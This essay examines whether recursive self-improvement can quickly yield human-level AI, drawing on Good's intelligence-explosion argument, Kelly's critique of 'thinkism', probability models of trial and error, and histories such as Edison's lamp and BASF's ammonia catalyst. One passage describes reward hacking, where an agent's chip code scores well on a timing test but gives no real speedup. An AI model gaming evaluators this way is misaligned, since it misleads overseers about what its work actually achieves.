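# Trial, failure and recursive self-improvement on the way to human-level AI

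## What is being claimed about failure and self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system's improvements make it, or its successor, better at producing further improvements. The idea dates from the early 1960s and remained a thought experiment for decades. It became practical when AI companies began giving parts of their own research to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and running code. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, such agents now write software, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, but people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. In the full version of RSI, an AI system would design and build its successor alone, and the AI developer Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026)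 that "we are not there yet".

People disagree about where this leads. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), a sceptic's essay, opens by describing a widespread belief among AI researchers and entrepreneurs that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that the self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff. Two much older claims underlie the dispute. The mathematician I. J. Good held that a machine good enough at design would design better machines, which would design better ones still. The writer Kevin Kelly held that no amount of intelligence replaces trying things out and watching some of them fail.

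### Good's argument

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, reasoned from biology that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then be mostly a matter of money, and a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, far faster than any science ever had. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

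The version people still quote came three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which was a good guess, and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. In the passage that organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument then runs like this:

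1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at every kind of intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is a kind of intellectual work.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines are better designers again, and the process repeats.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a term now used for the hypothesis that recursive self-improvement would raise AI ability at an accelerating pace. He thought the machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. It wasn't, but his argument doesn't depend on when the machine is built.

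Step 3 needs another premise, because a machine that designs better than people do can't necessarily design something better than itself. The premise is that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine. If it is their best work, and it is a better designer than they are, then its best work ought to be better than itself. This inference is reasonable, but it is weaker for modern AI. Good compared the machine with "any man", one person at a time, whereas a modern AI system is the work of a large organisation with years of discarded experiments behind it. A machine could be a better designer than each member of that organisation and still be worse than all of them together, at least until many copies of it work together. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, accordingly sets the threshold for superintelligence at a system more capable than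 large organisations of humans.

Human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people, is a lower bar. Good's explosion starts above that level, so his argument doesn't cover how AI reaches it. A weaker form of the loop can start earlier, though. Genewein and colleagues count AI that produces better training data for the next model as one form of recursive improvement, and think it plausible that this already happens. They also point out that frictions in finite systems usually slow runaway growth into an S-shaped curve. It is unknown at what point progress in AI research would slow in this way.

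Good's bigger omission is trial. In his account, a machine designs a better machine and the better machine then exists, with no testing in between. The editor had raised this difficulty in a note published with the 1962 essay, warning that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's point has held up better than the example, which was psychical research.

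### "Thinkism" and the reply to it

Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, based an objection on this point in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog, The Technium. He was responding to a scenario then in circulation, in which a smarter-than-human AI works out how to design artificial proteins in a few hours, orders them by email from commercial laboratories, and two days later has the parts of a nanodevice that can build more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly wrote that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

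Kelly argued that the scenario confuses intelligence with work. He used "thinkism" to mean the belief that a problem yields to anyone who thinks about it cleverly enough. Nobody can work out how a cell ages by reading all the existing papers, because the papers don't contain the answer. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but someone has to check them against the real system, which runs at its own speed. An intelligence that conducts no experiments, builds no prototypes and has no failures ends up with what Kelly called "thoughts but not results". He accepted that machines as smart as people are possible, that smarter ones probably are too, and that they would speed science up, but he denied that discoveries would be instant.

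Kelly's objection applies only partly to AI research. His best examples are processes that run at their own pace, such as a cell's metabolism. A candidate AI system is software, and the experiment on it is a computer run, so there is no such process to wait for. But someone still has to run the experiment and pay for the computing, and nobody knows the result beforehand. Anthropic, which expects much faster progress than Kelly did, describes ordinary AI research in similar terms: "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again". Outside the computer, his objection applies fully. The company concedes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

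Michael Anissimov's reply to Kelly, *Think Twice* (2013), grants that science needs experiments. It splits the matter into two questions: how much evidence a given mind needs to reach a given conclusion, and whether experiments can go faster than people are used to.

Anissimov suggested that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one needs a thousand to uncover. He collected cases in which people had everything they needed for an invention but failed to make it. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but microscopes that could reveal cells arrived only in the seventeenth century. He also cited a study in which half the respondents recognised Napoleon in a picture of six by seven pixels, about 168 bits.

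He listed four ways a machine could speed up experimentation. It could run each experiment faster, make each one more efficient, run many at once, or choose the most useful ones. His example of running many at once was a laboratory robot that performs 1,536 chemical tests in a single cycle.

The choice of experiments is the most interesting item on that list because it is the only one that answers Kelly with intelligence rather than equipment. It also has the least evidence behind it. The balloon and the lens show that people leave a lot of available knowledge unused, but Anissimov picked them with hindsight, and a clever Roman would still have needed a few failed attempts to build a balloon. If anything, the Napoleon picture counts against Anissimov. Its viewers could manage with 168 bits because they had already seen thousands of faces, including Napoleon's, so they already had most of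 the evidence. The ratio of ten to a thousand is a conjecture unsupported by measurement, but it is the right quantity to argue about. Kelly and Anissimov agree that experiments are necessary and that a superhuman AI would speed them up, but they disagree about how many a better thinker could do without.

### Attempts, failures and evaluators

The unit for counting experiments is the attempt, which is one cycle of proposing a change, building it, testing it, and keeping or dropping it. An attempt fails if its result is dropped because it is no better than what came before.

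*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that illustrates both terms. An outer agent proposes a rewrite of an inner agent's code. The rewritten inner agent then works through a set of AI research tasks on a fixed budget, and the system keeps the rewrite only if the average score beats the best so far. In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system kept seven. The other 92 failed, some because the code was too buggy to receive a score.

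Failed attempts were still useful, because the outer agent could read the earlier proposals and their scores before it wrote the next one. It also devised a "failure memory" for the final inner agent. When at least 15% of the inner agent's trial solutions had bugs, the inner agent copied up to three recurring error messages into the instructions for later trials. But agents can learn from a failure only if it is recognized as one. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents took on research questions from papers not yet published, and the human researchers behind those papers graded the work. The agents did not change course when an approach had become obviously fruitless.

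An evaluator registers failure. It is the test, measure or judge that decides whether a change counts as an improvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) count proof checkers, software tests, learned scoring models and human raters as evaluators. They include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement, since "better" has no meaning until something measures it.

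A bad evaluator makes failures look like successes. Reward hacking means scoring well on the evaluator without doing what it was meant to measure. For instance, an agent may write chip code that runs very fast in an isolated timing test but gives no similar speedup in a real training program. Srikanth and colleagues guarded against reward hacking by scoring every inner agent on data it never saw.

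### Three things called self-improvement

Much of the confusion about RSI comes from one word doing several jobs. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, offer a notation that helps:

X₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here X is the thing that changes, k is its version number, Φ is the feedback on how well it did, and I is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes.

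In the most common sense of self-improvement, a system gets better at a task, and X changes while I stays the same. In the training method STaR, for example, a language model writes out its reasoning on many problems, a filter keeps the reasoning that reached the right answer, and the model trains on what is left. The model gets better at the problems, but the procedure, which people wrote, is the same in every round. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the papers in their survey describe this bounded kind of improvement, measured against a fixed external test.

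The term "self-improvement" also covers AI that helps people build the next AI. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the problem to Claude, the company's AI model, which tried one setting after another, traced the crashes to a single debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Claude removed an obstacle from the work that produces its successors, though it did not redesign itself. This fits the description in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, in which each generation of AI systems contributes to building the next.

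Whether that counts as recursive depends on what "self" means, a question Salvaggio presses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly answers that the loop can run through a whole system of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, and need not involve one program rewriting its own code. The loop is recursive if the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show that this is happening.

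Good's argument requires something stronger, a system that gets better at improving, so that I itself changes. The eight-day run of AIDE² is a borderline case. Its developers call it recursive because each accepted rewrite became the agent that the next round edited, but the outer agent, which did the editing, stayed the same throughout. They therefore ran a separate "ignition test", in which they put an inner agent from the middle of the run into the outer role and compared it with the original outer agent, which human engineers had built. Each agent had three runs of 50 steps. The average final scores were 0.780 for the promoted agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The promoted agent got close to its final score in about half as many steps, but with only three runs per agent, Srikanth and colleagues rightly call the result inconclusive. The eight-day run produced a better researcher,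 but the test didn't establish whether it was also a better improver.

### What the dispute turns on

Good and Kelly may each be right about something, but their arguments don't establish how fast progress will be, because that depends on four quantities that neither of them estimated.

One issue is how many attempts an advance needs. AIDE² needed about fourteen proposals for each one it kept, and luck played a part, since two further runs of the same procedure kept only two and four proposals. Anissimov claims that a better thinker could need far fewer attempts.

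The AIDE² run averaged roughly two hours per proposal, compared with months or years for Kelly's biological experiments. Testing a proposal still took far more time and resources than thinking of it, so Kelly's point applied even though the run involved no cells or colliders.

The reliability of a test matters as much as the resources it takes to run, because even easy attempts are little use if nobody can tell which of them worked. Scores in AIDE² were noisy, and a rewrite that passed by luck would have become the base for everything after it. According to Chen and colleagues, systems that train on their own output do well where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrade where they can't.

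The last quantity is the effect of one success on the next attempt. Each gain in research ability makes further research more productive, but the remaining problems also get harder. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this balance as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. Above 1, the extra research outweighs the added difficulty and each gain leads to a larger one, while below 1 each gain leads to a smaller one and the effect dies away. Because the threshold is not a level of intelligence, a human-level system could fall short of it, and a weaker one with a good test and attempts that take few resources could in principle pass it.

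## How progress depends on the number of attempts

AIDE² kept seven of its 99 rewrites. We can judge whether seven is a lot by comparing it with the number of improvements a searcher with no skill would have found. Probability theory gives that number exactly under certain assumptions, and the more realistic models of trial and error each relax one of them.

### Blind search

Suppose someone makes a series of attempts that are independent of one another and come from the same pool of possible results. The first attempt is automatically the best so far. The second beats it half the time. The third has a one-in-three chance of being the best of the three, since each of them is equally likely to be. In general, attempt n sets a new record with probability 1/n, so the expected number of records in n attempts is

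1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 100 attempts, ln n is 4.61 and the formula gives about 5 records. For 10,000 attempts, ln n is 9.21 and it gives about 10. A hundred times as much work yields fewer than five extra improvements. To be exact, the expected count first reaches 10 at attempt 12,367, according to Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Records in Sequences of Random Variables*.

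Glick (1978), in *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards*, reported that these numbers surprise mathematicians as well as people who know little about logarithms. He checked them against 65 years of monthly rain and snow in Vancouver, which nobody was trying to increase or reduce. The formula predicts an average of 4.76 records in 65 years. Glick counted record highs and record lows for each month, both forwards and backwards in time, and the 48 sequences averaged 4.77.

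The median wait between records grows about 2.7 times longer with each new record, from 4 attempts between the second and third to 1,316 between the eighth and ninth. The mean wait is infinite, because a lucky early result can stand for an extremely long time. A long stretch without a new record is therefore normal, even when the pool still holds plenty of better results.

All of this holds however the results are distributed, but only if nobody learns. Glick pointed to a comparison between annual rainfall at Oxford and British athletics championships. Records were much more frequent in athletics, because training and recruitment kept improving. An unusually large number of records is therefore a sign that the attempts aren't blind. Fewer than 5% of blind series of 100 attempts contain ten or more records.

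AIDE² doesn't stand out by this test. If its starting agent counts as the first attempt, the run made 100 attempts and set eight records. Blind search would average 5.2 records, with a standard deviation of 1.9, so eight is well within the range of luck. The system may still have done better than guessing, because the formula treats the starting point as one more random draw, whereas AIDE² started from a working research agent, which is much better than most random edits of its code would be. A blind search starting from that agent would probably have set fewer records than the formula predicts. The number of successes is a poor measure of a search's quality unless one also knows how good the starting point was and how large the gains were.

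### How good the best result is

The size of the gains depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly results become rarer as they get better. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) proves a general rule that after n independent draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/n, apart from some random variation. So the best result is roughly the level that only one draw in n exceeds, which is easy to calculate from the distribution.

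With an exponential tail, the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x) in suitable units. Setting this equal to 1/n gives x = ln n, so the best result grows like the logarithm of the number of attempts. With a Pareto tail, which economists find in city sizes and personal wealth, the chance of exceeding x is x^(−α). Setting this equal to 1/n gives x = n^(1/α). A smaller α means a fatter tail, so extremely good results are more common.

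| Attempts | Expected records | Best result, exponential tail | Best result, Pareto tail with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 13.8 | 1,000 |

The number of records is the same under both tails, but an average record adds a fixed amount under the exponential tail and multiplies the previous best under the Pareto tail. Doubling the best result of 100 attempts takes 10,000 attempts with the exponential tail and only 400 with the Pareto tail. Under a bell curve, the best result grows even more slowly than under the exponential. *Extremes and Records* (Sabhapandit, 2019) shows that it grows like √(2 ln n), where n is the number of attempts, so going from 100 attempts to 10,000 puts the best result only about 1.4 times as far above the average.

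The only evidence here on whether ideas in AI research have thin or Pareto tails is indirect and comes from the whole economy. An earlier model by the economist Samuel Kortum produces steady economic growth from Pareto-tailed ideas, and it predicts that the number of valuable new ideas each year stays constant even as the number of researchers grows. If tails are thin, each new idea is a smaller improvement, so steady growth needs more and more of them. Jones finds that the numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all risen substantially, which fits thin tails. This evidence is suggestive at best, because people also file patents and publish papers for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas.

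Jones shows how thin tails can still produce fast growth. New ideas are often combinations of old ones, and N ingredients can make 2^N recipes, because each ingredient can be included or left out. With thin tails, the quality of the best recipe grows with the logarithm of the number of recipes, which is proportional to N. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does the quality of the best recipe.

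But somebody has to try the recipes, and thirty ingredients make more than a billion of them. In Jones's model, researchers evaluate every one. The economist George Akerlof is said to have objected to this kind of calculation because most of the combinations are "like chicken ice cream". In an older model by Martin Weitzman, the limit on growth is people's ability to process the rapidly growing number of combinations. That seems closer to AI research, where evaluating a recipe can mean training a model. A searcher able to reject bad recipes without trying them would have a great advantage.

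### When the parts depend on one another

So far each attempt has been a single draw, as if an engineer threw away the whole machine every time. In practice engineers change one part and keep the rest, but the change often upsets other parts. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a model of this. A technology consists of many parts, each with its own cost, and every attempt goes as follows:

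1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find the other parts that a change to it would disturb. Together with the part itself, there are d of them.
3. Give all d parts new random costs.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than the old sum. Otherwise restore the old ones.

The simplest case has one part, and each attempt draws a new cost for it, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the current cost is c, an attempt beats it with probability c, and a successful attempt halves it on average. On average, half of attempts succeed when the cost is 0.5, but only one in a hundred when it is 0.01. The average cost after m attempts is 1/(1 + m).

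When a change disturbs several parts, the new costs all have to be low at once, and the chance of that shrinks much faster as the design gets better. With d parts changing together, it falls roughly as c^d. The model also has a second difficulty parameter, γ, which describes how rare good versions of a single part are: the chance of drawing a cost below c is proportional to c^γ. McNerney and colleagues derive that after many attempts the total cost falls as

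m^(−1/(γd))

To halve the cost, a searcher must therefore multiply the total number of attempts by 2^(γd). If γ = 1, the total must double when each change affects only one part (d = 1) and increase 16-fold when each change affects four parts (d = 4). Cutting the cost to a tenth at d = 4 takes 10,000 times as many attempts.

The exponent does not depend on the total number of parts. A machine with many parts improves slowly for longer at the beginning, but it eventually improves at the same rate as a small machine whose parts are equally interconnected. This suggests that the difficulty of improving AI by trial and error depends less on the size of the system than on how far the effects of a typical change spread.

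The parts of a real technology differ in how many other parts must change with them, and the most interdependent part limits how fast the whole improves. In one simulation with seven parts, one part could improve only through changes that affected four parts at once, while the next slowest needed changes to only two. That part came to account for nearly all of the cost. The total cost stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly whenever an attempt to improve that part happened to succeed. The simulation chose changes equally blindly throughout, so a plateau or sudden jump in a technology is not good evidence that the people working on it have become worse or better at their jobs.

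The model is hard to test because nobody records the number of attempts behind a technology. Researchers usually substitute the number of units produced, as in the learning curves discussed in the next section. It is also hard to measure γ separately from d. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, addressed part of this problem by looking for signs of entanglement in patents. They took the 100 most-cited patents in each of 27 technologies and counted six words that tend to appear when one part causes problems for another, including "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome".

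The technologies improved by between 3% and 65% a year, and those whose patents used words like "fail" less often tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, with a p-value of 0.002. This is decent evidence for the direction of the effect, but it leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained, and the word count is a crude measure of how a machine's parts fit together.

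*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) estimates rates for 1,757 technologies, from 1.5% to 228.8% a year, and almost all of those above 36.5% depend centrally on software. This fits the model, since programmers deliberately divide their code into modules that interact as little as possible. It is less clear that AI models have this advantage. The code that trains a neural network may be modular, but a change to the training data can affect everything the finished model does.

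### Learning from failures

In the models above, the searcher discards each failed attempt and draws again. In *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked what happens if people carry something over from one failure to the next.

In their model, an attempt is made up of parts. For a grant proposal, these might be the budget, the preliminary data and the data management plan. For each part, the applicant finds the best version from the last k attempts, which has a score x* between 0 and 1. The applicant then either reuses that version, which takes no time, or writes a new one, which takes one unit of time and gets a random score. The chance of writing a new one is (1 − x*)^a, so applicants usually reuse good parts, and a larger a makes reuse more likely.

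If k is 0, the search is blind again, and attempts never get better or quicker. If k is unlimited, both quality and speed keep improving, and the time needed for attempt n falls as n^(−a/(a + 1)). Yin and colleagues found a sharp threshold between these two cases at k = 1/a. Attempts improve a little at first and then stagnate if k is below the threshold, but keep improving if k is above it.

The threshold exists because an applicant can lose a good part by writing new versions k times in a row, which pushes the good one out of memory. The chance of such a run is (1 − x*)^(ak). A part's typical lifetime is one divided by that chance, which is very long for excellent parts. Averaged over parts of every quality, the lifetime is finite when ak is below 1 and infinite when it is above 1. With a = 0.6, the threshold is k = 1.67, so an applicant who remembers only the last attempt gets stuck, but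 remembering the last two is enough to avoid this. Remembering three gives the same long-run rate of improvement as remembering every failure.

Yin and colleagues compared the model with three sets of records on subjects that have almost nothing in common, so any agreement between them is more impressive.

| Attempts | Size of the dataset | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health, 1985–2015 | 776,721 applications by 139,091 scientists | Funding |
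| Startups with venture capital, 1970–2016 | 58,111 companies involving 253,579 people | A stock market listing or a high-value merger or sale within five years of the first investment |
| Terrorist attacks, 1970–2017 | 170,350 attacks by 3,178 organisations | At least one death |

Neither luck nor steady learning alone could explain the records. The last failure before a success was better on average than the first, which would not happen if success were pure luck, although for startups the difference was only marginally significant. Losing streaks were also longer than luck alone would produce, whereas learning from each failure would have made them shorter.

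The model did better, and it predicts that some people get stuck and don't succeed by trying again. The researchers classed people and organisations as unsuccessful if they had made no further attempt for at least five years after their last failure. This group's size was of a similar order of magnitude to the successful group's, and its members had failed about as many times before they stopped. Those who succeeded therefore hadn't tried harder, at least by number of attempts.

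The two groups differed in the time between failures. Among those who later succeeded, the gaps got shorter along the curve that the model predicts, but among the rest they didn't. The difference was already visible at the second failure for grants and startups, and less clearly for attacks. The two groups' first attempts were equally good, but only those who later succeeded did better on their second. The most demanding test was an equation linking how fast the gaps shrink to how long the runs of failures last. Yin and colleagues estimated the two quantities separately, and the results were consistent with the equation in all three datasets.

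A simple statistical model using only the timing of a scientist's first three failed applications ranked a future winner above a future non-winner almost 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The timing pattern is well supported, but its explanation is less secure because nobody observed k. For grant applications after 2008, the researchers had the abstracts and could count the new medical subject terms in each one. Among successful applicants, that number fell along with the gaps between applications, as it should if they were reusing more of their earlier work. There weren't enough abstracts from unsuccessful applicants to test the claim about them. A scientist who resubmits quickly may also just have a bigger laboratory and more time to write.

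### What a smarter searcher would change

The most obvious way AI can help is by making more attempts. More attempts help in all of these models except stagnating search with a short memory, but the gain is usually small for the number of attempts added. Ten times as many blind attempts produce 2.3 more records. In the model with interlocking parts, with γ = 1 and d = 4, ten times as many attempts lower the cost by 44%.

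One way to aim better is to filter proposals before testing them. If an AI system could discard nine bad proposals out of ten without losing any good ones, the benefit would be the same as running ten times as many tests. Even Anissimov's ratio of ten experiments to a thousand, if it is fixed, amounts to a factor of 100. With d = 4, a factor of 100 cuts the cost to about a third. After that, the next halving again takes 16 times as many attempts.

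The other kind of aim changes the exponent. McNerney and colleagues assume that each attempt ignores everything known about the current design, and they admit that "an intelligent designer should be able to do better". Suppose a designer worked from the current version, and every attempt had a 10% chance of cutting the cost by 10%, however good the design already was. Costs would then fall by about 1% per attempt and halve every 69 attempts, indefinitely. This depends on improvements never getting harder to find. A later section covers how close AI research comes to this, using the returns parameter, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A designer could also reduce d by rearranging the technology so that its parts interfere less, which makes every later attempt more likely to succeed.

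In the model by Yin and colleagues, remembering more failures doesn't raise the long-run rate once memory is past the threshold. Judgement could matter more. In an extended version of the model, people can't always tell which of their earlier versions was best, and at the extreme they pick among them at random. This suggests that a perfect memory is of limited use to an AI system that can't reliably evaluate its own attempts.

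But the basic model also leaves out learning from other people's failures and understanding why something failed. An applicant in the model only knows that one budget scored better than another. If thousands of AI agents could read one another's failed experiments and work out the causes, the model's pessimistic conclusion about long memories might not apply to them.

Science gives engineers explanations of that kind. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises earlier models of technical progress, including the one with interlocking parts, for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. It also describes a simulation by Brian Arthur and Wolfgang Polak in which logic circuits evolved towards several design goals. Complex circuits appeared only after simpler working ones they could build on. A searcher with a good theory might get through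 the intermediate designs in far fewer attempts, but it might still have to build them.

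## How many failures earlier inventions took

In models of trial and error, the number of attempts is assumed to be known, but inventors seldom counted. Even with good records, it is unclear what should count as one attempt, and people who retell the story of a famous invention tend to raise the number.

### Edison's lamp

Thomas Edison ran hundreds of experiments before his bamboo lamp, according to the historians at Rutgers University who edit his papers, whose newsletter is quoted in Uncommon Content's *Electric lights in England* (2015). They say that nobody, including Edison, counted the lamps. His electric lamp is still the usual example of success after thousands of failures. The Franklin Institute's *Edison's Lightbulb* quotes him as recalling that he tested "no fewer than 6,000 vegetable growths", and Time says his team tried more than 6,000 materials before finding carbonised bamboo.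 In a version of the story on Today in Science History, he tells a friend that he now knows 700 things that won't work, but he seems to have made that remark about a battery.

*New Light on Edison's Light*, in Invention & Technology, reconstructs a different story from the laboratory's notebooks and letters. An incandescent lamp glows because a current heats a thin filament. From autumn 1878, Edison spent about a year on platinum filaments, which kept melting or breaking, and on dozens of devices meant to cut the current before the filaments melted. In October 1879 he turned to carbon, and within weeks a piece of carbonised cotton thread worked. The laboratory's records don't mention the 40-hour lamp of 21 October that electric companies later celebrated. Works in Progress describes a carbon lamp that burned for 13 hours.

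Other inventors had tried carbon for decades, and it had always burned up. Edison had better vacuum pumps, which he had developed to make platinum last longer, and they removed the air that carbon needs to burn. He had also calculated that lamps with a high resistance would allow thinner copper wires. Electrical power is voltage times current, so ten times the voltage delivers the same power with a tenth of the current, which much thinner wires can carry. The resistance of each lamp, which is voltage divided by current, must then be a hundred times higher. Carbon thread had that high resistance, and it survived in the better vacuum. An idea that failed in one design can succeed in another, so engineers sometimes have to retry failed ideas after other parts have improved.

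Each trial was fairly quick. One of Edison's assistants recalled, in a reminiscence on NPS History, that experimental lamps lasted "from a few minutes to many hours". Most of the search for plant fibres came after the lamp worked. A notebook in the Thomas A. Edison Papers lists one of the first bamboo lamps, number 1,248, in July 1880. Dyer and Martin's 1910 biography, on Project Gutenberg, describes the expeditions that followed to Japan, Brazil, Jamaica and Florida in search of a better fibre. The later expeditions found nothing better than the bamboo from Japan.

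The factory also kept experimenting. Its manager, Francis Upton, mentioned 2,744 experiments in his *Letter from Francis Robbins Upton to Thomas Alva Edison, June 19th, 1884*, according to the archive's summary, though the Rutgers newsletter gives the number as 2,774. The thousands of experiments in the legend therefore have some basis in fact, but they mostly went into improving a lamp that people could already buy.

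### The ammonia catalyst

The German chemical company BASF carried out a better-documented search. In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber showed the company that nitrogen and hydrogen would combine into ammonia, the raw material for fertiliser, under high pressure with a suitable catalyst. A catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up. Haber's best one was osmium, which was far too rare for factory use.

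Alwin Mittasch led the search for a replacement. He had no theory to predict which substance would work, so his team built small reactors that each took about two grams of catalyst in a removable cartridge, and ran many of them side by side. Historians usually put the total by early 1912 at roughly 6,500 tests of 2,500 substances, or about seven tests a day. The team settled on iron with small amounts of other oxides. They had found a promising version within months, when a sample of Swedish iron ore did unexpectedly well, and much of the remaining work went into finding out which impurities had helped.

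Meanwhile Carl Bosch's engineers were building the large reactor. Their first steel vessels burst after about 80 hours because hydrogen got into the steel and weakened it. Bosch solved this with a soft iron lining. Since neither team had to wait for the other, BASF could go through thousands of failed catalysts without building thousands of reactors. BASF's *Ammonia Reforming* dates the company's first industrial operation of the process to 1913.

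Developing the ammonia catalyst didn't require a full explanation of how it worked. More than a century later, researchers are still working out how the added oxides keep it active and stable (Fritz Haber Institute, *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis*, 2025).

Better prediction can shorten such a search. New Atlas reports that chemists at the University of New South Wales wanted a catalyst for another way of making ammonia, and used machine learning to narrow more than 8,000 possible combinations of 13 metals to 23. *Discovery of a new catalytic promoter on par with decades of study* describes a search for an additive that helps turn propane into propylene. The search took a few weeks and fewer than 100 experiments.

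These are real examples of the saving that Anissimov conjectured. The reduction from 8,000 to 23 is larger than his factor of 100. But part of the saving came from earlier research, which had already picked out the metals the chemists started with. The chemists also didn't test the other combinations, so they can't know whether they missed a better one.

### Wings in a box

The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had calculated, according to NASA's *Wright Wind Tunnel Models*. They were building one glider a year, and *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel* says that finding a workable design at that rate could have taken several lifetimes.

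The Wright brothers built a wind tunnel and two balances, one for lift and one for the ratio of lift to drag. According to NPS History, they tested more than 200 small wings in about two months, or three or four a day. They then studied about 45 shapes closely. The published wing data they had blamed for their gliders' poor lift turned out to be mostly right. Much of the error in their lift calculations came from a standard figure for air pressure, about 50% too high, that engineers had used since the eighteenth century.

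The brothers used the results to design their 1902 glider and the propellers of their 1903 aircraft, as Benson explains. They had never tested the 1902 glider's wing in the tunnel, according to Centennial of Flight's *Testing Lilienthal Mechanical Math Demonstrations*. They didn't need to, because by then they knew how lift and drag changed with a wing's shape and could work out how an untested wing would perform.

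Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, also started small. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud* recounts that he had worked on aerodynamics for 17 years and had flown large powered models. The War Department gave him $50,000 for a version that could carry a pilot. The aircraft fell into the Potomac on 7 October 1903. A second launch, on 8 December, also failed, nine days before the Wrights flew. The government and the public then lost faith in Langley's designs, according to WETA's *The Langley Aerodrome* (2012).

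A small test is useful only if the property it measures carries over to the full-sized machine. Langley's models had misled him about strength. He kept the structure of a successful model in an aircraft four times as large, but according to an explanation quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, such a structure could not hold at that size. If every length grows fourfold, wing area grows 16-fold and weight 64-fold, so each square metre of wing has to carry four times the load. The Wrights had measured how air flows around a shape, which changes much less with size.

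### Rockets

SpaceX lost its first three Falcon 1 rockets and reached orbit with the fourth, on 28 September 2008. The first failed in March 2006, when a corroded nut led to a fuel leak and a fire. On the second, a year later, propellant sloshed in the upper stage until the rocket lost control. On the third, in August 2008, the lower stage hit the upper one just after they separated, because a new engine kept pushing slightly after shutdown. Engineers had missed that push on the ground because air pressure hid it.

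To prevent another collision, SpaceX waited a few more seconds before separating the stages on its next flight, which launched eight weeks later. It could launch that soon because it knew exactly what had gone wrong and had another rocket ready. It was nearly out of money, so if this fourth attempt had failed, there might not have been a fifth.

Starship, SpaceX's much larger rocket, flew 15 times between April 2023 and mid-November 2026, after 11 flights by prototypes of its upper stage. Its success rate depends on who judges it. By a common count, ten of the 15 launches succeeded. SpaceX also called the first launch a success because the rocket cleared the pad, although it then spun out of control. *SpaceX launches Starship on successful test flight* (Cameron and Kovac, 2026) counted the July 2026 flight as a success even though the booster exploded when it hit the water. SpaceX cut the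 September mission short (Fitzpatrick, 2026, *SpaceX brings Starship home early after first orbital flight*).

In November the launch tower caught the returning Starship spacecraft for the first time, but the booster had to come down at sea, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). SpaceX had hoped to catch both, which none of Starship's 15 flights has yet done.

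Flights three to six counted as successes, but the next three, which used a redesigned upper stage, all failed. A major redesign brings new faults, which is one reason to be careful about fitting a smooth curve to a record like this.

### The first atomic bombs

The uranium bomb of 1945 had no full test before it was used. It worked like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another to make a mass large enough for an explosive chain reaction. Physicists had measured how neutrons behave in uranium and could calculate the mass they needed. They could also test the gun with harmless metal. The design's first nuclear explosion came on 6 August, when the United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima, killing tens of thousands of people.

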